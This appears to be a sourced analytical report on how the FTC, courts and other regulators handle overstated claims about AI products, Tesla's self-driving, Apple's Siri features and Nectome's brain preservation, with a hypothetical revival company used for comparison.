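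Evidence about academic essays does not support a claim about blog posts, just as Archive Co.'s evidence from six pigs does not support a claim about people who died overnight. The final order also requires Workado to notify customers (Goodman and Metrey, 2025, *FTC Issues Final Order Against AI Developer Over False Accuracy Claims*), but it does not specify how much testing would be enough. *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (Crowell & Moring, 2025) describes the standards for AI performance claims as still developing and predicts that they will require information about how a model was tested and trained.

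IntelliVision and Evolv made absolute claims, which are especially risky because one counterexample can refute them. The FTC alleged that IntelliVision lacked evidence for its claims that its system had zero bias and that nobody could fool it with a photo or video. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology undermined the company's claims.

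Evolv said its scanners would detect all weapons. According to the FTC, in October 2022 a student carried a seven-inch knife past one of them, and someone used it to stab another student. The school then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. In 2023 Evolv introduced a setting meant to catch more knives, but it warned customers that some would still get through and that they might need extra staff. The staffing advice was hard to reconcile with Evolv's promise to cut labor costs by 70%. Evolv denied wrongdoing, according to Government Technology's *FTC Slams Weapons-Detection Tech Firm Evolv for Marketing*.

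A brain-preservation company that says it preserves "every connection" or "all the information" takes the same risk. A laboratory could refute the first claim by finding broken connections in one properly processed brain, whether or not revival is possible. The second claim is harder to refute because scientists would first have to agree on what information revival requires.

The technology advertised in the Cox Media case did not exist, so the question of its accuracy never arose. One sales pitch read, "Creepy? Sure. Great for marketing? Definitely." Cox offered territories with a radius as small as 10 or 20 miles, but the people on its email lists lived all over the country, according to The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026). The FTC added that a working version would also have broken the law, because clicking through an app's compulsory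 terms does not count as agreeing to have one's home monitored.

### Business buyers and suppliers

Cox's customers were small businesses, Evolv sold to schools and stadiums, and Air AI sold to business owners. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) reports that seven of the eight most recent AI-washing cases up to May 2026 concerned marketing to other businesses. The law firm notes that the FTC has long protected businesses when they act as consumers, but finds this run of cases unusual.

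Fleischaker warns that the FTC applies the same rules on deception and evidence no matter how sophisticated the buyer is, although it reads an advertisement as the intended audience would. So an AI developer that tells a hospital its system can replace radiologists needs evidence for that claim, though it might not have to explain terms that every radiologist knows.

In the Cox case, the FTC also charged MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, which had supplied Cox with marketing documents, sales pitches and answers to customers' questions. It alleged that both companies had themselves deceived customers and had given Cox the "means and instrumentalities" to do so too. Under that doctrine, a company can be liable for equipping someone else to mislead buyers.

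Cox said that its local marketing team had relied on a supplier's material and had withdrawn it quickly. It still agreed to pay $880,000, and each supplier agreed to pay $25,000. Therefore, neither a seller that blames its supplier's material nor a supplier that left the sale to another company can count on avoiding FTC action.

If the laboratory that makes Archive Co.'s chemicals also wrote the line "Tests prove it" for Archive Co.'s web page, the FTC could pursue both companies. A laboratory that sold only the chemicals would be much safer, because it would have supplied nothing deceptive.

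### Why some customers get money back

Since *AMG Capital* ended refunds under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which authorizes injunctions, customers' chances of getting money back have depended heavily on which law the company broke. Section 19 still allows refunds if a company has broken one of the FTC's specific trade rules. Otherwise the agency must obtain an administrative order and then file a second lawsuit, which takes longer.

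The largest sums came from get-rich schemes partly because the FTC has specific rules on selling business opportunities and on telemarketing, which let it ask a court for money directly. It sued Growth Cave under both sections, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Relief*. The FTC says the scheme cost consumers nearly $50 million, and the co-CEOs' assets for sale include a multimillion-dollar house.

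Inside Privacy's *FTC Challenges Deceptive Artificial Intelligence Claims* reports that the FTC accused Cleo AI of violating both Section 5 and a more specific consumer protection law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act. Congress lets the FTC enforce that act as if it were one of the agency's own rules.

A large judgment doesn't help customers if the company has spent their money. Air AI agreed to an $18 million judgment, but the FTC suspended most of it because the company and its operators could not pay the full amount. They had to pay $50,000, less than 0.3% of the total.

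DoNotPay and Cox agreed to pay in settlements. The FTC accused Cox of breaking only the FTC Act, so without a settlement, DLA Piper points out, the agency would have had to take the slower route. A company may still prefer to settle, since that is cheaper than years of litigation and avoids a finding that it acted dishonestly.

The FTC sued Evolv under Section 13(b) and tried a substitute for refunds. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) required Evolv to let certain schools cancel multi-year contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Two of the five commissioners wrote separately about whether the agency could or should use this remedy.

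Ferguson, then a commissioner, thought it "a closer question" whether the remedy counted as an injunction. One argument that it did is that the order required Evolv to send notices and to stop collecting fees from schools that cancelled. Holyoak (2024) supported the complaint but objected to giving customers a unilateral right to cancel. All five commissioners nevertheless voted for the settlement, and because Evolv had agreed to it, no judge had to decide the question in a contested case.

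Cancellation would help a client who was paying Archive Co. in installments, but not one who had paid the full $50,000 in advance. The company has probably broken no specific trade rule unless, for example, it lied in telemarketing calls. The client who paid in advance would therefore have to hope for a settlement, a successful second lawsuit or action under state law.

### The Rytr reversal

The Commission was unanimous about DoNotPay and Evolv, but it split 3–2 over Rytr in 2024. Rytr's subscribers could generate unlimited product reviews from a few generic words. The majority objected that the tool added specific details the user had never supplied, so the review would almost certainly be false if published. Some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews. The FTC therefore charged Rytr with supplying the means to deceive, and with an unfair practice likely to flood the market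 with fake reviews.

Ferguson and Holyoak dissented. Ferguson argued that the possibility of someone using Rytr's tool for fraud did not make the tool itself illegal, and that punishing Rytr on that basis threatened to "turn honest innovators into lawbreakers". According to Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the FTC adopted this reasoning when it set the order aside in December 2025, and added that almost all tools have both legal and illegal uses.

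The dissenters had a point, since a customer could generate a draft and correct it before posting. The majority's worry was also reasonable, because honest customers rarely need thousands of reviews and have no use for details about experiences they never had. BABL AI's *FTC Cracks Down on Deceptive AI Claims and Schemes* notes that fake reviews themselves remain unlawful under other rules.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had told the FTC to review past orders and to make sure that its open investigations did not rest on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". Rytr had not asked for relief, and Skadden could find only one or two other times in the past two decades when the FTC had reopened and set aside a final order on its own initiative.

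Skadden describes the result as a dual approach. The FTC has mostly stopped pursuing AI companies over what their products can do, but it still pursues false statements about those capabilities. The Cox case, including the charges against the suppliers, fits this approach. In its Rytr decision, the Commission criticized the old charge as too broad but accepted that a company is properly liable for supplying deceptive sales material. DLA Piper believes the Cox complaints were the first to use the doctrine since that decision.

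The Commission's priorities could change again. The Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the President may remove FTC commissioners, according to *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (July 14, 2026)*, which leaves the agency less protected from a White House that disagrees with it. The FTC has also begun to use the concept of deception against state regulation of AI. In a policy statement proposed in July 2026, it warned companies that they may deceive consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws such as Colorado's, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*.

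### How many cases there are

Law firms' counts of these cases differ widely. DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026), published in February, counts three cases filed since April 2025 over deceptive marketing claims about AI. It names Workado and Air AI, but the third case is unclear, since the FTC sued Growth Cave in February 2025, before that period began. It also says that Workado's case ended in 2026, although the FTC finalized that order in August 2025. Three months later, the same firm counted Cox as the thirteenth AI-washing case since 2024, which is compatible with the earlier count because the two cover different periods.

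Fleischaker's count of more than a dozen cases in 2025 alone is harder to reconcile with the other counts. DLA Piper's thirteen include cases from 2024 and 2026, so it must have counted fewer than thirteen in 2025. Fleischaker includes cases "associated with" AI washing but does not list them. A broad definition could include the case against Cleo AI, which Inside Privacy treats as an AI case because the company's app uses AI to decide how much money to advance. Listing the cases behind a number would let readers of a brief or board paper check it.

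### Present capabilities and promised earnings

The FTC's cases against DoNotPay, Evolv, IntelliVision, Workado and Cox all concerned claims about what their products could do at the time of sale or how the companies had built them. Growth Cave's claim about automation was of the same kind. DoNotPay's case would be the obvious precedent for a company that claims to have already built AGI. The FTC could ask for tests comparing the system with people across the range of work the company says the system can do.

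Promises of earnings are different because they are forecasts. Ascend, one of the sellers of online stores targeted in Operation AI Comply, told customers that their stores would earn five figures a month by the second year. Like "Revival by 2060", this claim gives a result and a date. Ecommerce Empire Builders advertised $10,000 a month, and FBA Machine advertised a "7-figure business" that was "risk-free".

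The FTC has acted against these statements, so a company can't avoid Section 5 merely by putting its claim in the future tense. Ecommerce Empire Builders and its owner agreed in May 2025 to stop selling business opportunities and to hand over assets for refunds, according to the FTC. *FTC Shuts Down AI-Driven Business Opportunity Scheme*, from Advertising Law Updates, reports that FBA Machine's operator also accepted a permanent ban. The order against Growth Cave covers false claims that a product "will use" AI to increase profits.

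But the FTC had two advantages in the earnings cases that it would lack against Archive Co. First, according to the FTC, nearly all the earlier customers who bought shops from Ascend had failed to make the promised money. Sales of revivals have not yet produced any results to compare with the promise. Second, an FTC rule requires sellers of business opportunities to have written evidence for an earnings claim when they make it. No equivalent rule covers forecasts of revival or AGI, so the agency would have to argue that the company, by making the forecast, implied it had a reasonable basis for it.

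Fleischaker advises companies to separate what they hope to do from what they can do now, and suggests that phrases such as "we are working on" may carry a different risk from present-tense claims. This is sensible advice, but none of these settlements establishes that such wording is safe, or what evidence would support an honest forecast of a technology that nobody has built.

The change in policy also makes an FTC case over an AGI forecast more doubtful. A developer could argue that a case over its timeline would burden innovation in the way the Action Plan warns against. The agency could answer with Ferguson's testimony to Congress in April 2026, in which he described its AI cases as encouraging growth by "targeting bad actors who undermine innovation through deception". That answer would be strong if the developer had invented its date, but much weaker if its researchers sincerely believed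 the date and had published their reasons.

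## Products sold on AI features promised for later

Few of the FTC's AI cases depended on a company missing a promised delivery date. Missed dates matter much more in two disputes involving Tesla and Apple. Tesla has sold a Full Self-Driving package for its cars since 2016, and Apple advertised a more capable version of its voice assistant, Siri, in 2024.

### What Tesla told buyers

On October 19, 2016, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told a press conference that every car leaving the factory had the hardware for "Level 5 Autonomy". Engineers grade driving automation from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, the driver is responsible for the car, while a Level 5 car needs no human driver on any road or in any conditions. Tesla stated on its website until August 2024 that all its cars had "the hardware needed for full self-driving capability", according to the *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and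 Appointing Counsel* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

Musk also gave dates. In January 2016 he tweeted that in two years an owner in Los Angeles should be able to summon a car from New York. At the October press conference he said he felt good about the goal of showing a Tesla drive itself from Los Angeles to New York "by the end of next year without the need for a single touch". In May 2017 he tweeted that the demonstration was still on for that year and that any Tesla built since the previous October would be able to make the trip. In 2019 he wrote that when Tesla made the drive that year, everyone with Full Self-Driving would be able to make it too. As of August 2025, Tesla did not dispute that it still had not provided this capability.

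Thomas LoSavio, who leads the buyers' lawsuit, bought a Model S in early 2017. He paid $5,000 for Enhanced Autopilot, a set of driver-assistance features, and $3,000 for Full Self-Driving. He says he assumed the self-driving software would arrive within a year or two.

Tesla has since upgraded its cameras and computers more than once. Hardware 3 was one improvement on the equipment Musk had described in 2016. On an earnings call in 2024, he said of Full Self-Driving buyers that "we're going to have to upgrade people's hardware 3 computer". He added that this would be painful and that he was glad so few people had bought the package.

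### Tesla's defense

Tesla's *Motion to Compel and Stay Pending Arbitration and Motion to Dismiss* (2022) argued that buyers knew their cars were not autonomous, and that the company had never promised to release full autonomy to the public by a particular date. Musk had often said that a release would need long testing and approval from regulators, whom Tesla did not control. Tesla also kept improving the software. "Mere failure to realize a long-term, aspirational goal is not fraud," its lawyers wrote. They cited a ruling from earlier that year in which a federal court in New Mexico rejected a fraud claim over similar statements.

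This is a decent defense of the forecast, since engineers often miss deadlines in good faith. The drive that Musk described in October 2016 was also a demonstration by Tesla, not a delivery to customers. His January 2016 tweet was about a feature for owners, but he said only that it "should" work in two years. The defense is much weaker for the hardware claim, because a statement that a car already contains the necessary equipment is not a goal.

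Tesla also had two defenses that did not depend on whether it had told the truth. The first was that LoSavio sued too late. Tesla argued that if he took the 2016 forecast literally, he knew by the end of 2017 that it had failed, so the three-year limit for a fraud claim ran out in December 2020. He sued in September 2022. The second defense was that four of the five original plaintiffs had agreed to arbitration, a private hearing in place of a court. They had accepted an arbitration clause when they ordered their cars online and had not opted out by letter within 30 days. The court sent a group of plaintiffs to arbitration, and LoSavio, who was not bound by such a clause, continued in court.

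### Why the hardware claim went further than the forecast

In May 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed LoSavio to pursue claims over both the hardware statement and the cross-country forecast, which shows that a chief executive's dated forecast can be grounds for a lawsuit. According to Claims Journal (2024), Lin found that he had sufficiently alleged that the statements were misleading, but she did not decide whether they were. She dismissed the warranty claims and let the fraud, negligence and consumer-law claims continue.

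In August 2025, Lin allowed classes of California buyers to sue together over the hardware statement but not over the forecast, mainly because of how many buyers were likely to have seen each one. Tesla sells directly to customers and doesn't use conventional advertising, so Lin inferred that almost everyone who spent thousands of dollars on the package had read the web page describing it. The hardware statement had been on that page for nearly eight years. Musk had made the cross-country forecast only four times, there was no evidence that it had ever appeared on the website, and his 2017 tweet had drawn about 300 responses.

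The court therefore did not rule that forecasts are exempt, or that this one was honest. But its reasoning shows why a claim about existing hardware is easier to challenge than a forecast. LoSavio's technical expert said that the sensors on every version of the car had trouble in bad weather, which a court can check by examining existing cars. A failed forecast provides much less evidence. To win on fraud, LoSavio would have to show that Musk knew in 2016 that the trip would not happen in time, and the fact that it didn't happen cannot prove what he knew.

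Tesla's website warned that self-driving depended on "extensive software validation and regulatory approval". This qualified the company's forecast by giving a reason for delay, but Lin held that it did not negate the hardware statement, since a buyer could believe both that the car had the right equipment and that regulators had yet to approve its use. The warning might even count against Tesla, because LoSavio had evidence that the company had never applied in California to deploy a car at Level 3 or above. Lin thought it was a proper question for the whole class whether the warning had lulled buyers into blaming regulators for a technical problem.

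Lin had earlier dismissed a claim based on a Tesla video with the message that the person in the driver's seat is there only for legal reasons and that "the car is driving itself". The car was driving itself, though allegedly not well, and the video gave no date for full autonomy.

Tesla appealed against the class ruling and won. On October 16, 2026, three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the classes because the plaintiffs could not show that every member had been exposed to the hardware statement. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) notes that the decision did not concern the merits and that the case is still pending. The drivers have asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. Another owner has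 filed a proposed nationwide class action, Waller's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), on behalf of people whose cars have Tesla's older hardware, up to version 3. (A shareholder suit over Musk's statements about the technology failed on appeal in December 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025) reported.)

After ten years, no court in the buyers' case has decided whether either statement was false. The Ninth Circuit's ruling matters well beyond cars, because few people will pay lawyers to recover $3,000 on their own. Buyers have a harder time suing together when a company makes its boldest claims in interviews and tweets than when it prints them on the order form, even if the tweets persuaded them.

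### The California licensing case

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car manufacturers and dealers, challenged Tesla's wording without needing to assemble a class of buyers. In November 2023, it filed accusations against both of Tesla's licenses over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and a website statement that the system was "designed to be able to" make trips with no action by the person in the driver's seat.

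Tesla had relied on that sentence in its defense against LoSavio, stressing the word "designed" to argue that the website did not describe a finished product. The DMV counted the sentence among the false advertisements because the cars could not operate autonomously when Tesla published it and still couldn't in December 2025. Tesla also argued that the DMV had known about the two names since 2014 and 2016, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading autopilot marketing* (2026). The administrative law judge disagreed and placed the naming in "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

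The judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licenses for 30 days. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), published on December 16, the agency adopted the judge's findings but put the manufacturing suspension permanently on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to fix its use of "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would take effect. In February 2026 the DMV decided that Tesla had done enough, according to ClickOrlando's *California regulators decide not to suspend Tesla sales in the state* (2026). Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing and now calls the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

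About two years after it filed its case, the DMV got a finding that Tesla had broken the law, while the buyers are still waiting for a ruling. But the only penalty at stake was a suspension, and people who had paid for the package got nothing from the case. The DMV also did not have to decide whether Musk's dates had been reasonable, because it could compare the product names with what the cars did.

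### Apple's missing Siri features

Apple launched the iPhone 16 in 2024 with AI features called Apple Intelligence. Some of the most attractive were upgrades to Siri, which would understand what was on the screen, use the owner's personal information and carry out tasks across several apps. Apple's web page listed these upgrades and other features under the heading "Available Now".

The NAD, the advertising industry's self-regulator, reviewed Apple's page as part of its routine monitoring. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims* (2025) reports that several features, including image generation and the link to ChatGPT, arrived in stages between October 2024 and March 2025. The NAD concluded that "Available Now" conveyed that they would all work when the phone went on sale, and that Apple's footnotes were neither clear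 enough nor close enough to the heading to correct this. The features had arrived by the time the NAD published its decision in April 2025, but it still faulted Apple because the claims lacked support when first made.

Apple had not yet released the Siri upgrades. During the inquiry, it told the NAD that it would not release them on the original timeline, changed its advertising, and permanently withdrew a video demonstration called "More Personal Siri". Apple said it disagreed with the findings about features that were now available, but would follow the recommendations.

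Buyers had already sued Apple in *Landsheft v. Apple*, a case described in Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026). In May 2026, Apple agreed to settle for $250 million without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement covers about 37 million devices, including all iPhone 16 models and some iPhone 15 models sold between June 10, 2024 and March 29, 2025.

Buyers had not paid separately for the new Siri, so the plaintiffs had to estimate its price. They surveyed consumers and concluded that the Siri advertising had added 5.5% to the price of a phone. On an average price of about $1,110, that is $61 a phone, or $2.26 billion for all 37 million phones. The settlement is 11% of that total.

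Apple's $250 million settlement would come to less than $7 per device if it were divided among every device covered. But many people won't file claims, and AppleInsider's *Claim your $25 in Apple's $250 million settlement over delayed Siri features* (2026) puts the payment at $25 per device, which could rise to $95. At $25 each, the fund would cover 10 million devices before legal fees. Claims are due by December 21, 2026.

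Apple had some reasonable arguments that no court ever ruled on. It had said that features would arrive over time, some of them did, and people buy iPhones for many reasons besides Siri. It also argued that any loss disappears once the company delivers the feature, citing a 2013 case in which a Hewlett-Packard software update had ended the claim. *Bought an iPhone 2 years ago?* (Schenck, 2026) links Siri's big AI upgrade to iOS 27, which arrived in September 2026. A late update is worth something to a person who still has the phone but nothing to someone who has sold it, and two years is a large part of a phone's useful life.

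### How much weight the self-regulator carries

The National Advertising Division's approach to availability claims is close to the Federal Trade Commission's rule that an advertiser must have its evidence before the advertisement runs. If a company advertises a feature as "Available Now" in September and launches it in March, the September claim was still false. A company advertising a feature due in March should give that date next to its mention of the feature.

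The NAD's position on staged demonstrations is less settled. Because Apple withdrew its Siri video, the NAD never reviewed it and treats the claims as if it had told Apple to drop them. Google also unlisted a demonstration of its Gemini model after the NAD inquired, according to Loeb & Loeb. The law firm advises companies to treat a demo as a claim about what the product does now, and to have lawyers check for hand-picked outputs and edited response times. This advice is prudent, although the Tesla video shows that a court may be more forgiving if the machine really did what was filmed.

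The NAD's recommendations have no legal force, but its findings can cost a company money in lawsuits. The lawyers in *Landsheft* filed their complaint about a month before the NAD announced its decision, then quoted the decision in an amended complaint as evidence that the advertising was deceptive and mattered to buyers. The NAD also got the wording changed in a few months, while the California DMV took more than two years.

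### Four questions to ask about a dated promise

Together the disputes suggest four things to check. No court has adopted them as a test.

| Question | Tesla | Apple |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company give a date? | Yes for the cross-country drive (the end of 2017, later 2019). The hardware claim concerned cars already on sale | Yes: "Available Now" |
| Did buyers pay for the promised feature? | Yes, as a separate item that cost LoSavio $3,000 | Only within the price of the phone, by an estimated $61 |
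| Did the company know better? | No ruling. Musk admitted in 2024 that some cars needed a new computer | No ruling, but Apple knew which features it had released |
| What did buyers get once the date had passed? | Software updates and, for some, the promise of a new computer | Late features and a share of $250 million |

If a company promises a feature by a certain date, buyers can easily see when the promise is broken, but they also know when to act, and Tesla used this against LoSavio. If the feature has a separate price, the loss is easier to calculate. A separate price also helps show that the claim mattered to buyers. Lin left out people who had bought only Enhanced Autopilot, because full self-driving hardware wasn't central to what they were paying for.

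Of the four, what the company knew matters most for a forecast and is the hardest to find out from outside. Engineering schedules, test results and applications to regulators can show it. If a company says it is waiting only for regulators' approval, a challenger should check whether it has ever asked for it.

A remedy provided after the promised date may reduce what the company owes. Apple's settlement left open whether such a remedy can defeat the entire claim.

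### When the date is decades away

Suppose that a customer pays $50,000 in 2026 to Archive Co., the imaginary seller of "Revival by 2060". The question about price is easy to apply here, since revival is almost the whole reason to pay. The promised date is much less useful because the customer's right to sue could expire long before it. According to Tesla, the time limits for California consumer and warranty claims are three or four years from the purchase. A court can extend them if a buyer could not reasonably have discovered the problem, but without an extension the customer's right to sue would expire by 2030, three decades before Archive Co. could miss its deadline.

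Archive Co. could also do little to remedy a failure after the promised date. Tesla can replace a computer and Apple can send out an update, but if Archive Co. learns in 2045 that its chemicals destroyed something essential, it cannot preserve the brain again.

The distinction between forecasting a feature and claiming that existing hardware can support it carries over best to other speculative products. Tesla told buyers that their cars already had all the hardware full autonomy would need and that only the software was missing. Nectome similarly claims that its method keeps all the information a revival would need. Both companies tell customers that they have the essential part now and that the rest will follow. Nobody had built a Level 5 car when Tesla made its claim, so nobody could be sure what equipment one would need. Nobody can be sure what information a revival would need either,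 because nobody has revived a preserved brain.

People challenging Tesla's claims benefited when the company later replaced its hardware and Musk conceded that the older computers were inadequate. A brain-preservation customer may never get such an admission, and would have to rely on experts, tests of preserved tissue, and any messages the company's scientists exchanged when it took the customer's money.

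## Brain preservation and digital copies sold as a way back to life

When Nectome first presented its service to the public in 2018, its riskiest claims were about a future that nobody could check. In its second presentation, in 2026, the riskiest claims are about what its method does now. Its founder, Aurelia Song, has published enough test results for outsiders to compare those claims with the evidence.

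### The 2018 pitch

In March 2018 Nectome was about to pitch to investors at Y Combinator, which funds start-ups. On its website, Nectome asked, "What if we told you we could back up your mind?" According to Donnelly's *Nectome Wants to Preserve Your Brain for Decades* (2018), the price was $10,000 and 25 people had already paid. One of them was Sam Altman, then president of Y Combinator and now chief executive of OpenAI, who said, "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud."

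Altman had paid a refundable deposit for a place on a waiting list, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Among 25 People on Waitlist for 'Fatal' Brain Preservation*. Korosec (2018), in *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup*, put the total deposits at more than $200,000 and noted that the service was not yet for sale. Refundable deposits limited what customers could lose, but they would not excuse a misleading claim.

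People who back up a computer expect to be able to restore it, so the slogan implied a way back to life. Altman seems to have understood it that way, although one investor's remark is weak evidence of what the public would have thought. When Live Science asked about the science, Song gave a caveat that was missing from the slogan. She said Nectome did not expect to revive a consciousness from the connectome, the map of a brain's connections, and called it only the "vital first step" towards accurate models of brains.

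MIT was then working with Nectome under a federal research grant, using some of the company's chemistry to improve images of mouse brain circuits. After the publicity, MIT told Nectome that it would end the arrangement. The MIT Media Lab explained that MIT had considered the science behind the company's commercial plans and "certain public statements that the company has made". The lab said that nobody knew which molecules a brain must keep to hold its memories, so nobody could tell whether any preservation method kept enough of them. It also said that nobody could measure or create consciousness, so it was unclear how anyone would know whether a computer simulation of a brain was conscious.

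MIT objected to the inference that preserving a brain's fine structure preserves a mind, which is also the hardest part of the 2026 offer to defend. It did not dispute that Nectome's chemistry preserved that structure, and it reported no tests of its own.

### Three statements in the 2026 offer

Song's announcement, *Less Dead*, contains three statements that a challenger should consider separately. She writes that "we can be confident that preservation actually works" and that Nectome has the evidence to say "we preserve all the information that would be needed for revival". She also admits that the technology to revive a preserved person does not exist yet.

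The admission is effective. Song makes it near the top and again in the conclusion, in ordinary type, and sets no date for revival, which leaves a regulator little to challenge compared with the claim "Revival by 2060". Some of the surrounding language is warmer. The announcement opens with "Come with me if you want to live", a line from *The Terminator*, and Song writes near the end that the future "loves you and wants to welcome you back". Few readers would take either line as a statement of fact.

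Song says she wants to offer "something that verifiably works, not a shot in the dark". "Works" could mean that the procedure keeps a brain's fine structure intact, or that it preserves enough for someone to bring the person back. Song uses the second meaning when she writes that, according to current theories of neuroscience, the method retains enough information for future technology to restore a person. Sellers are responsible for every reasonable meaning of their claims, so Nectome needs evidence for both.

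Buyers care how much damage the preservation process does. One person who had signed up said in a discussion that, based on third-party checks, the process seemed to do less damage than some people survive after nearly drowning in very cold water.

It helps Nectome that Song published the announcement on LessWrong, an online forum whose readers enjoy scrutinizing evidence, and offered to spend several hours answering their questions. But she also wants to reach a wider public, including her readers' parents and grandparents.

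### What the tests found

Most of the evidence concerns whether a preserved brain is traceable. A brain is traceable if a scientist with a detailed three-dimensional image of it could follow each synapse (the junction where one neuron signals to another) back to the neurons it joins.

Song describes the outside checks in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund* (2026). In *Huge leap for brain preservation* (2026), Clark shares a *New Scientist* article about the pig experiments that Nectome published in March 2026.

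| Brain | When preservation began | Who judged it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig, prize entry, 2018 | Before death | Two outside neuroscientists | Traceable |
| Pigs, early attempts in the 2026 study | About 18 minutes after death | Nectome's team | Clear cell damage |
| Pigs, later attempts in the 2026 study | Just under 14 minutes after death | Nectome's team | Excellent fine structure in the samples |
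| Rat, witnessed test | About 5 minutes after the heart stopped | A prospective funder, who consulted neuroscientists | Traceable |
| Man aged 46, body donated to science | About 90 minutes after death | One outside neuroscientist | Not traceable |

The best of this evidence comes from the Brain Preservation Foundation's prize. The neuroscientist Ken Hayworth started the foundation in 2010 to demand proof from people who claimed to preserve brains. To win, an entrant had to preserve the connectome of a whole large mammal's brain, according to the foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images*.

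Hayworth watched Song work for three days, put tamper-proof stickers on the samples whenever he was not observing them, and made the images himself. Nobody can image an entire pig brain at that level of detail, so he took random samples from many regions. Sebastian Seung, another neuroscientist, judged the samples with him.

But the judges assessed a different procedure from the one now on sale. The prize-winning method has to begin before death, which end-of-life laws do not allow for people, and Song says she spent nine years adapting it. The winners were Song and her employer at the time, 21st Century Medicine, according to Fight Aging!'s *Large Mammal Brain Preservation Prize Won Using a Method of Vitrifixation*. When Song writes in Nectome's announcement that "we've won" the prize, a buyer could easily think the judges had approved the company's current service.

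The 2026 pig study comes much closer to what a client would get, because the team waited until after death. It has two weaknesses as support for a claim about whole brains. First, the *New Scientist* article that Clark shares describes samples from the brain's outermost layer. Song has also published an image of a region at the back of the brain, but at lower resolution. Second, according to Future Timeline (2026), the study had not yet been peer reviewed when it appeared, which matters when a regulator asks whether qualified people have evaluated the research objectively.

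The most useful finding for a buyer is that there is little time to preserve a brain after circulation stops. A difference of about four minutes separated damaged pig brains from excellently preserved ones. *How Long Is the Brain Perfusable After Global Ischemia?*, a review of research on this problem, explains that without circulation, the brain's small blood vessels progressively lose the ability to carry preservative.

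Nectome says it must start preservation within 12 minutes of death. That is slightly stricter than the pig results suggest, unless the two figures are measured from different moments. Because of the time limit, Nectome takes no emergency cases and depends on legal medical aid in dying. Customers who die suddenly or have no access to such aid cannot use a preservation they have bought, though they can pass it on to another person.

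Andrew Critch, cofounder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, watched the rat test before deciding whether to support a grant. Afterwards Song stored half of the rat's brain at −32°C and put the other half in an oven at 60°C overnight, to simulate at least a week at room temperature. Critch used a random number generator to pick four slices from each half and had a laboratory at Berkeley prepare them for the microscope. He concluded that both halves were in excellent condition and recommended an investment of $550,000, which Nectome has received.

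Critch had a good reason to look for faults, since he was about to advise on spending other people's money. He and Song also checked the whole brain by eye for large failures and found none. But the sample was only eight random slices. If one slice in ten had been badly preserved, there would still be a 43% chance (0.9^8) that all eight looked good, so the test cannot support a claim about every synapse.

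Song puts the number of synapses in a human brain at about 250 trillion. If the method destroyed one in a million, the client would lose 250 million, and random sampling would almost certainly not detect the damage. The client might never notice the loss either, but in that case Nectome should claim to preserve nearly all synapses, which would be much easier to defend.

The human result is the hardest to reconcile with the company's offer. Song calls it the best-preserved whole human brain she has seen, but Hayworth did not think it was traceable, and the chemicals never reached some regions. "Looking at the degree of damage scares me," Song writes. To her credit, she published the image herself. The result fits her argument that speed is essential, since the delay was more than seven times the company's 12-minute limit. For the same reason, it doesn't show that the method would fail within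 that limit.

Nobody has shown that it would work in a person either. Song still wrote in the announcement, "We are capable of preserving every neuron and every synapse in the brain." That overstates the evidence from pigs, which is good, and presents a prediction about people as a current ability. Nectome could instead say that its method has kept animal brains in excellent condition in the samples scientists examined, that it expects the same in people, and that it had not yet preserved a client when it opened its sale.

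In May 2026 Nectome was still preparing to move from animals to clients, according to Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026). It was also seeking certification from the Brain Preservation Foundation for human preservation, which it expected within the year. But an archived statement from the foundation, *BPF Video Series Episode 1 of 8*, described validation as a process that might take "a number of years". A buyer who sees the foundation's name next to Nectome's should ask whether it refers to the old prize or to a certificate for the present service.

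### Whether a preserved brain holds a person

If Nectome preserved its first client as well as it preserved its best pig, it would have good evidence that preservation works in the first sense. It still would not know whether it had kept "all the information" needed for revival.

Song has a serious answer to the objection she hears most, that nobody can revive a preserved person and so nobody can prove that preservation works. She points to the Frozen Zoo in San Diego, where Kurt Benirschke began storing cells from endangered animals in 1975. Nobody had cloned a mammal then, but Benirschke did not need to know how the cells would be used, because biologists already knew that DNA carried heredity and that cold could preserve cells. Scientists are starting to use the samples 50 years later.

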